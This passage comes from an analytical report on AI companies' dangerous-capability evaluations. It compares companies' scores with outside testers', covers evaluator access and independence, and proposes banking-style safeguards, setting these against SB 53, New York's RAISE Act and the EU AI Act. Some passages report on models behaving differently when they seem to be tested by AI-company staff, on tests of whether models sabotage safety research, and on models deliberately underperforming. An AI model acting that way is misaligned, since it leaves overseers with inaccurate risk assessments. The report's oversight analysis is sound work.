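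The method of counting successes could have mattered more in another of Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 3.7, in which the model had to write an efficient program for removing near-duplicate data. It succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, or 13%, below the 20% threshold. Anthropic had once planned to count a coding task as passed if a model solved it at least once in ten tries. A model that succeeds 13% of the time has about a 76% chance of passing under that rule. Anthropic might have chosen a higher threshold with that rule, but the result can depend heavily on a counting method that few readers would notice.

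### When outsiders agreed or found less

Outsiders do not always get better results from a model than the company's own employees do. In one Anthropic trial, participants spent up to 12 hours writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without help from Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic employees scored 57% on average with the model and 27% without it, while participants from an outside company scored 50% and 24%. The model roughly doubled both groups' scores, so there is no sign that the employees made less effort to use it.

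Google also reported that outside testers broadly agreed with its own findings on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both found that the model had improved markedly at cybersecurity. An outside group that tested for chemical and biological dangers found the model's answers too general to help an attacker, which matched Google's conclusion. This is only moderate evidence, because Google summarised the findings and its staff decided how serious they were.

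In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's results supported OpenAI's Critical cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's earlier tests gave less alarming results than OpenAI's own. Both outsiders used different tests from OpenAI's, so they could check its overall finding but not any particular score.

METR was less reassured than Anthropic about automated AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in the February Risk Report, because METR's research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. In November, METR called a crossing of the AI-research threshold plausible, shortly before Anthropic announced one. METR was mostly assessing Anthropic's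 evidence and reasoning, not repeating its tests.

Direct comparisons of scores are hard to find for recent models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 519 evaluations cited in 75 public safety documents for AI models and found that 68% were internal. Outsiders often design their own tests, as Google asked its testers to do in 2025. This makes the testing more independent but leaves no matching company score to compare.

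RE-Bench has also become too easy to reveal much about the best models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, which uses METR's records and pass-or-fail scoring, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a success rate of 97%. Anthropic's testing methods may also have improved since 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credited the company with "strong elicitation" in its tests of autonomous research and of models pursuing their own goals.

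### What a gap in scores can show

A company may get a lower score than an outsider without intending to, because its staff were in a hurry or less skilled at this kind of test. According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, whether a team has found the limit of what attackers could do with a model depends on how the team's labour and skill compare with the attackers'. The paper recommends repeating tests as techniques improve, because a score that was accurate when published can later become too low. Testers in general have had to catch up with the technology. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots.

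Outsiders also have incentives that can skew their results. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluators are under pressure to produce dramatic findings because these attract attention. A company's score could therefore be lower than an outsider's partly because the outsider looked for the most alarming result. This matters less when a computer can check the answer, as in Glazunov and Brand's tests, than when the result depends on judgement.

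A model may also behave differently depending on who is testing it. In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported an experiment that gave models the same tasks but changed who they seemed to be talking to. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but they could make a company's results differ from an outsider's even if both used identical methods.

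As with the banks, evidence of motive would have to come from a pattern across many tests. The gap between companies' scores and outsiders' should widen as a model approaches a costly threshold. But an honest company with weak methods can produce a similar pattern. Suppose an outsider's better methods always triple the odds that a model solves a task:

| Company's score | Outsider's score | Gap |
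|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 9 points |
| 40% | 67% | 27 points |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points |

If the threshold is 50%, the gap is widest just below it, even when the company makes the same effort every time. A fairer test would compare thresholds that are expensive for the company to cross with ones that are inexpensive, using models that the company had placed at similar distances from the threshold. A wider gap at the expensive thresholds would be hard to explain by lack of skill.

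Nobody seems to have tested whether the gap between companies' scores and outsiders' scores is larger when crossing a threshold would be costly for the company. Stein-Perlman called the examples "cherry-picked" and said that public information did not allow a systematic analysis. If gaps typically varied by about 20 percentage points and a costly threshold added 10 points to the gap, researchers would need roughly 60 pairs of scores for costly thresholds and another 60 for cheap ones, and they would still miss the effect one time in five.

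Larger collections of scores do not show whether companies under-detect danger when they test themselves. EvalEval's *A reporting layer* covers 134,652 reported results, 8% of them from the model's own developer. It finds that 78% of the results omit at least one detail of the test setup, and that different parties' scores diverge at a rate of 21%. That rate does not show which party scored higher or how much a high score would have hurt the company.

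Another approach would be to compare a company's danger tests with the tests it uses to advertise. Google's model card lists Claude Sonnet 3.7's score on hard science questions as 78.2% with one attempt and 84.8% with several. Stein-Perlman notes that Anthropic allowed one attempt in its danger tests of AI research. In its cybersecurity tests of the same model, Anthropic allowed between 5 and 30. A consistent difference would suggest that companies try harder when they want a high score, but these few examples are too mixed to establish one.

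### What limits outside testers

An outsider can also miss dangers if the company gives it too little time or access. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limits.

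Such limits can greatly change a result. In Glazunov and Brand's buffer overflow tests, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.99 with 20 attempts and 0.40 with one. An outsider who could make only one attempt would have badly underestimated the model. So when an outsider with poor access agrees with a company, that is weak evidence that the company was right, but a higher score from such an outsider is strong evidence that the company's score was too low.

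Outside testers also get different kinds of access. The outside groups that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro had several weeks, but they could use only an early version and could not see inside it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research. They could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. Without the full reasoning, a tester is less likely to notice that a model suspects it is being tested or is deliberately underperforming.

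Most of this access is voluntary. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore "have to stay on [the companies'] good side". METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access to their models. The document lists 15 reports on specific models and marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three cover Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, that anyone can download and test without permission.

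Leading American companies agreed in 2026 to let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. The government did not disclose the terms, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, so it is unclear how much outsiders will learn from the results.

Companies often also control what evaluators may publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which evaluators could publish only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) includes among its options one in which evaluators disclose that a review took place but not what it found. This protects sensitive information, but the public could not tell a critical review from a favourable one.

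Some terms for outside evaluators improved during 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which gave METR more non-public information and editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access similar to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact sensitive information but not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

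Critics told Krywko that this might not be enough. Lilian Edwards, a specialist in technology law, expected decisions about redactions to be political and commercial. She and Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, also worried that evaluators who worked alongside a company's staff would lose their independence. But Chiodo thought auditors needed access to people more than to documents, and access to people is hard to arrange from a distance.

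### What companies did with outsiders' findings

An outside test does little good if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for public evidence of companies' responses to such tests. It examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings.

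Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or company that might point to a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks. The study classed 179 of them as significant risks and checked whether the company had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to link the response explicitly to the finding. The study found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86%).

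The true response rate to these warnings is probably higher than 14%, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much. A company that fixed a problem privately, or announced a fix without crediting the outsider, would count as not having responded. Companies have good reasons to keep some security fixes quiet. In its updated review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, for instance, METR took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, and readers would not have known about them if METR had kept its review private.

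The study also does not measure under-detection directly, because it starts with dangers that outsiders had already found and does not compare the outsiders' scores with the companies'. It is more informative about the consequences a company faces after an outside finding. The study found signs that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action. By contrast, most of the ECB's formal decisions on banks' risk models restricted a model.

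## Which banking safeguards could work for AI safety frameworks

The ECB could restrict banks' risk models because capital requirements are compulsory and the law makes a supervisor responsible for checking them. Outside findings about AI models rarely have such legal backing. Governments could provide it, and they might borrow several safeguards from the bank rules and the Gujarat trial, but AI differs from banking in ways that limit each one.

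A supervisor can ask a bank for 1% more capital, but safeguards for AI models come in steps, and protecting a model from state-backed hackers may cost vastly more than the level of security below it. Banks can check their risk estimates against the borrowers who default each year, but there is no comparable record of whether AI models have helped anyone build a weapon. A disaster could cost more than the company is worth, so a fine afterwards would come too late. Banking has standard risk weights, but there is no agreed test of dangerous abilities in AI models. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so a regulator has too few cases to detect bias by averaging across them.

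### A floor under a company's own rating

The Basel output floor limits how far a bank's own risk figure can fall below a standard one. An AI version could limit how far a company's safeguards may fall below the level that a standard rule implies. Suppose there are five levels, from ordinary misuse filters at level 1 to a halt in development at level 5. A regulator works out a standard level for each model from the computing power used to train it, its scores on public benchmarks or its predecessor's rating. The company may go one level lower, but no further:

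level applied = max(company's own rating, standard level − 1)

If the company's tests put a model at level 2 and the standard rule puts it at 4, the company must apply the safeguards for level 3.

Like the Basel floor, this rule catches the largest errors without anyone having to prove them. With a standard level of 4, a company whose honest rating is 3 gains nothing by reporting 1 or 2. But a company whose honest rating is 4 can report 3 and avoid the level 4 safeguards. A bank that slightly understates its risk saves a little capital, while an AI company that does the same could save the whole cost of a higher level. Under-detection is most likely in close disputes over a single level, so the floor would miss much of it.

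A regulator could remove the one-level allowance, so that the company's own tests could only raise the level. The standard rule would then have to be good enough to work on its own.

The computing power used to train a model is hard to disguise, and a regulator can know it before any testing starts. California's SB 53 already uses it to decide which models the law covers. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If efficiency tripled in a year, a developer could then match a model at that threshold with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, and the new model would fall outside the law.

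Public benchmarks are unusual in that companies advertise their scores, so a company that held a score down to avoid safeguards would also make its product look worse. This advantage doesn't extend to abilities that few customers pay for, such as making a pathogen more dangerous. Benchmarks can also quickly become too easy, as RE-Bench did.

Using the predecessor's rating as the baseline would stop a company from dropping several levels at once, but its ratings could still slide from 4 to 3 to 2 over successive releases. The regulator could prevent this by instead using the highest rating any of the company's earlier models had received. A mistakenly high rating would then restrict the company indefinitely unless it could appeal.

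The danger also depends on how a company releases a model. Anterola and colleagues multiply a model's expected harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model that the public can use through the company's servers. The factor is lower for a model restricted to trusted users. It can be higher for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. A floor set without this factor would be the same for all three kinds of release.

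Their attempt to quantify cyber risk shows how rough a standard rule would be. They define expected harm as the number of attacks, times the chance that an attack succeeds, times the damage a successful attack does. They start from worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. An AI model that raised the total by 1% would therefore add between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. They found the evidence on biology too thin to support any number. A floor would be least reliable there, although failing to detect that a model had crossed a biology threshold could do some of the worst harm.

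### Common reference tests

Bank supervisors learned a lot by asking 32 banks to rate the same borrowers. The direct equivalent would be to ask every AI company to test the same model. An outside body could choose the tasks and a model that anyone can download, so no company would have to reveal an unreleased one. Each company's safety team would then use its usual methods. If three companies got the model to solve about 60% of the tasks and a fourth got it to solve 35%, the fourth company's elicitation would probably be weak.

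A company could try harder on the shared model than on its own, so the exercise would be a better measure of its testers' skill than of their usual effort. It would still be useful, because a company that did well on the shared model could not plausibly blame a lack of skill if it then reported much lower scores for its own model than outside testers got.

The companies could also run the same tests on their own new models, with the same tools, time limits and number of attempts. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold, measured the same way at each company, with companies free to set stricter ones. They think this is feasible for some cyber risks, because OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's only cyber threshold describe roughly the same harm. OpenAI's Critical threshold has no counterpart at the other two companies. For automated AI research, they would measure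 the usual rate of AI progress and look for a model that breaks the trend, which they say already covers all three companies' definitions.

A fixed set of tests goes out of date, and a company can train its models on the questions, deliberately or not. The outside body would have to keep the questions secret and replace them often. It would also need good questions. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A bad common test could be worse than several different ones, because every company would miss the same danger and their similar results would look reassuring.

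Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer SpaceXAI, has suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Rivals have the necessary skill, and because they gain if a competitor's release is delayed, they would be biased towards finding danger. They might therefore exaggerate it, and they would learn a lot about the competitor's model. Some people think the companies compete too fiercely for the idea to work (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

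Cotra raises the more basic problem that a claim must be precise enough to be wrong before anyone can verify it. On loss of control, no company's public claims even cover all the important questions. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may show only that training taught the model to do well on it. Cotra would therefore put more effort into open-ended outside investigations that publish their evidence, which would also make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

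This is a good reason not to start with a standard test for loss of control, but it is a weaker objection to standard tests of hacking, where a computer can check whether an attack worked.

### Penalties when later evidence contradicts a rating

A bank's capital requirement for trading rises if its losses exceed its forecasts too often. Similarly, an AI company could pay a penalty if outsiders tested its model after release and found a dangerous ability that the company had said was absent.

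The company would first have to make a claim that outsiders could check. For example, it could state the probability, p, that testers with a fixed budget will show within six months that the model has crossed a threshold. A regulator would then fine the company F × (1 − p)² if the testers showed this and F × p² if they did not, where F is the maximum fine. The company's expected fine is lowest when it states the probability it believes.

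Take F = $100 million and a company that privately thinks the probability is 40%:

| Stated probability | Fine if testers show a crossing | Fine if they do not | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $36 million | $16 million | $24 million |
| 5% | $90.25 million | $0.25 million | $36.25 million |

Understating the danger costs the company $12.25 million on average. If doing so saves it $50 million in safeguards and delay, F would have to be more than $408 million for honesty to be less expensive. An honest company would then pay an average fine of about $98 million, so the regulator might return a fixed sum to every company, as in Colliard's scheme for banks.

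The numbers are invented, but they differ greatly from those in current law. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

A large penalty would also give a company a reason to obstruct the testers, so the law would have to guarantee them time and access. Testing methods improve after a release, and it would be unfair to fine a company for missing an ability that only a later technique could reveal, so the regulator could count only methods known at the time. A catastrophe that bankrupted the company would be harder to deal with, because the company might be unable to pay the penalty.

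SB 53 contains a mild form of this device. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators added the exception late in the process and lowered the maximum fine, which had been $10 million.

The exception is fair to companies that make honest mistakes, but it gives companies less reason to test thoroughly, because one that ran few tests may sincerely believe its model is safe. Leitner and Yilmaz warned of the same effect in banks. A court could decide that a belief based on poor tests was unreasonable, but without an agreed standard test, it would have little to compare the company's tests with.

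### Testers assigned and paid from a pool

Governments could adapt the reform that reduced false pollution reports in Gujarat. Every large AI developer would pay into a fund. For each new model, an independent office would choose a tester at random from a list of qualified groups, pay it a fixed fee from the fund, and have a second group repeat some of the tests.

Most current proposals have developers choose and pay their own verifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a popular type of scheme in which governments license private verifiers to certify that developers meet safety goals, and developers would typically select and pay the verifiers. Licensing can exclude incompetent verifiers, but a developer can still choose the most lenient licensed one, a risk that also existed with Gujarat's certified auditors.

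*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends several protections that would be easier to adopt than a pool. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between companies and auditors. The paper also recommends an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the American body that inspects the accountants of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues consider it urgent to explore payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

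Testers can have personal and professional ties to companies as well as financial ones. METR says it takes no funding from leading AI developers, but critics have questioned its independence. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to a man who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR replied that the man joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at leading companies are well suited to testing models.

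Random assignment does not increase the number of groups able to do the testing. If only three groups can test for biological dangers and a company releases four models a year, at least one group will test two or more of them. Its staff would still have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, especially if they might want to work there.

Gujarat's bonus for accuracy would also need changing, because an AI model can score low whether its tester is unskilled or lenient. The office could pay the bonus when a tester demonstrates an ability that the company had missed and a second group reproduces the result. Requiring this confirmation would give testers less reason to exaggerate danger. A tester who correctly found nothing would earn no bonus, so the fixed fee would have to cover a thorough test.

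AI Frontiers would instead put pressure on developers by making them buy liability insurance. The insurer's own money would be at stake, so it would want an accurate estimate of the risk and could charge careless developers more. This addresses the conflict of interest well, but insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, and there are none for AI catastrophes. An insurer can also go bankrupt. Brundage and colleagues note that insurers are already asking governments to rule on excluding AI risks from their policies.

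Whoever chooses the tester, someone has to act on the findings. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix the problems they find. The law also has to cover the right systems. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) argues that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

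### Making a crossing cheaper, or presuming one

A regulator can also reduce what a company gains by missing a danger. Version 3 of Anthropic's framework did this by dropping the implied promise to pause, but that weakened protection. Other changes can reduce the burden on a company whose model crosses a danger threshold without weakening the requirements.

A company can build its safeguards before it needs them, as Anthropic did for biology, and a regulator could require this for the next level up. Developers could share the designs of their filters and security systems so that they don't each pay for the same work. Governments could also accept confidential reports, so that a company could give a warning without spurring on its rivals. SB 53 has such a channel. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary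 of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

A presumption works differently, by changing what follows from an unclear result. The company must apply the safeguards unless it can rule out a crossing. Suppose a model is in fact below the threshold and the safeguards would cost 100. A quick set of tests has a 60% chance of leaving the question open, while a thorough set has a 10% chance, and otherwise the tests correctly rule out a crossing:

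| Rule | Expected cost of safeguards after quick tests | Expected cost of safeguards after thorough tests |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards only after a finding of danger | 0 | 0 |
| Safeguards unless danger is ruled out | 60 | 10 |

The company has no reason to pay for thorough tests under the first rule, but it would pay up to 50 more for them under the second. The presumption gives it a selfish reason to test well, even if no regulator can tell a good test from a bad one.

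The company could still claim to have ruled out a crossing on weak evidence, so somebody else should judge whether the evidence is good enough. A presumption that a company adopts voluntarily also may not last. OpenAI acted on such a presumption when it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's 2024 policy had one for all its thresholds, but Anthropic has since dropped it for AI research.

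Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. Unless the developer can show that the model is an exception, it must assess and reduce the model's risks, though the Act does not prescribe a particular level of safeguards.

The main drawback of presuming that a model has crossed a capability threshold is that the presumption can become permanent, because a crossing gets harder to rule out as models improve. That seems acceptable if the presumption only triggers affordable safeguards, such as misuse filters. If it triggered a halt in development, a permanent presumption would amount to a ban that nobody had decided to impose. A sensible rule would presume a crossing when the safeguards are affordable, but would halt development only if someone other than the company found that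 the model had crossed the threshold.

### What exists in December 2026

Most current schemes leave both the threshold and the choice of tester to the company:

| | Who sets the threshold | Who tests | Who pays the tester | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company | The company, with outsiders if it wishes | The company | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company | The company, with outsiders if it wishes | The company | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
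| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The company | The company and, with exceptions, outsiders | The company | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Connecticut's pilot | In schemes of this type, the state sets goals | Up to five approved verifiers | Typically the company | No certificate to use in court |
| Planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The new body | Undecided | Not announced | Not announced |

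SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties, and each model's report must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but a company can comply without involving any. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore still move a threshold that its models are approaching, but it must do so publicly. Only California's Attorney General can sue for fines under the law.

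California considered much stronger rules. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly independent audits. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, its fines went up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $500 million of computing to train, the maximum fines would be $50 million and $150 million. According to an earlier California Assembly analysis, a early draft of SB 53 also required outside audits, but only from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require them.

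New York's RAISE Act uses California's language on frameworks, but developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Before the act took effect, legislators cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

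The final version of New York's law also dropped the outside audits but kept a charge on large developers to fund oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York will therefore collect money from developers, as a testing pool would, but won't spend it on testers. The new oversight office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and so has experience with firms that assess their own risks.

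The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. They define their own risk levels but agree to elicit a model's abilities at least as well as realistic attackers could. They also agree to appoint independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find anyone qualified. These commitments address two of the main ways a company can under-detect danger, although each company still picks its evaluator.

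European fines can also be much larger. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could owe up to €900 million for breaching the Act, more than a truthful forecast required in the invented example. The European Commission gained the power to impose these fines in August 2026.

Connecticut's pilot, part of a law enacted in spring 2026, rewards companies with a certificate that would help them defend themselves in court but not protect them completely. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers to issue these certificates. A verifier that refuses a certificate may lose the client. With so few verifiers, the state could easily assign them to companies in rotation, which would remove much of the conflict of interest at almost no cost.

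### An industry body and a federal bill

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a shared standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027 (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order did not get enough support in the Trump administration.

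The AI body would be modeled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency oversees its work. No government would oversee the AI body, and its founders have not said how it would enforce its rules. A company that disliked a ruling could leave unless membership were compulsory.

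The proposed standards body may also lack important members. Li (2026), on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the first round of assessments is not expected to include Meta. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Li also reports that the founders have not decided whether the body will test models itself.

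Common standards would still make the three companies' ratings easier to compare, which would be an improvement. But the companies that would bear the burden of crossing a threshold would also have the most influence over where the thresholds are set.

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go further. Members of Congress proposed it on 23 July 2026, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. OpenAI supports the bill's outside reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). As of 17 September, none of the AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this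 Summer*, 2026).

### The case for company-written rules

There is a serious argument for letting companies write their own frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, points out that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. AI also changes so quickly that a government may lock in a bad policy by acting early or leave people exposed to harm by waiting. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that can inform later laws.

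Company rules can also change faster than official ones. Anthropic redefined its AI-research threshold three times in 2026, and at least some of those changes corrected real flaws. The Basel Committee agreed on its output floor in 2017, and the EU will not apply it in full until the 2030s. An AI threshold that took that long to change would be useless for most of the time it applied. And if every company followed one official threshold and it was wrong, none of them would be using a better one.

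But these arguments justify letting companies write the thresholds much more than they justify letting companies choose who checks them. Knowing a model well helps a company decide what to test for, but it is no reason for the company to select and pay the outsider who repeats the test. The Carnegie study itself relies on governments to verify what companies say, and predicts that California will need a stronger evaluation system than it has now.

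The best banking safeguards to start with are those that need the least agreement about thresholds. A regulator could assign testers from a pool and have every company test the same model, while letting each keep its own framework. It could then introduce a presumption for safeguards that companies already know how to build. Large penalties need reliable outside tests first, and a floor needs a standard rule, which does not yet exist for biology.

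New York could begin sooner than most because its new office can issue rules that add to what developers must report. Requiring outside tests might be difficult, since legislators removed audits from the law. But the office could try to require confidential records of every model a company has assessed, including the number of attempts allowed in each test. Researchers could then use these records to test whether cost influences ratings.
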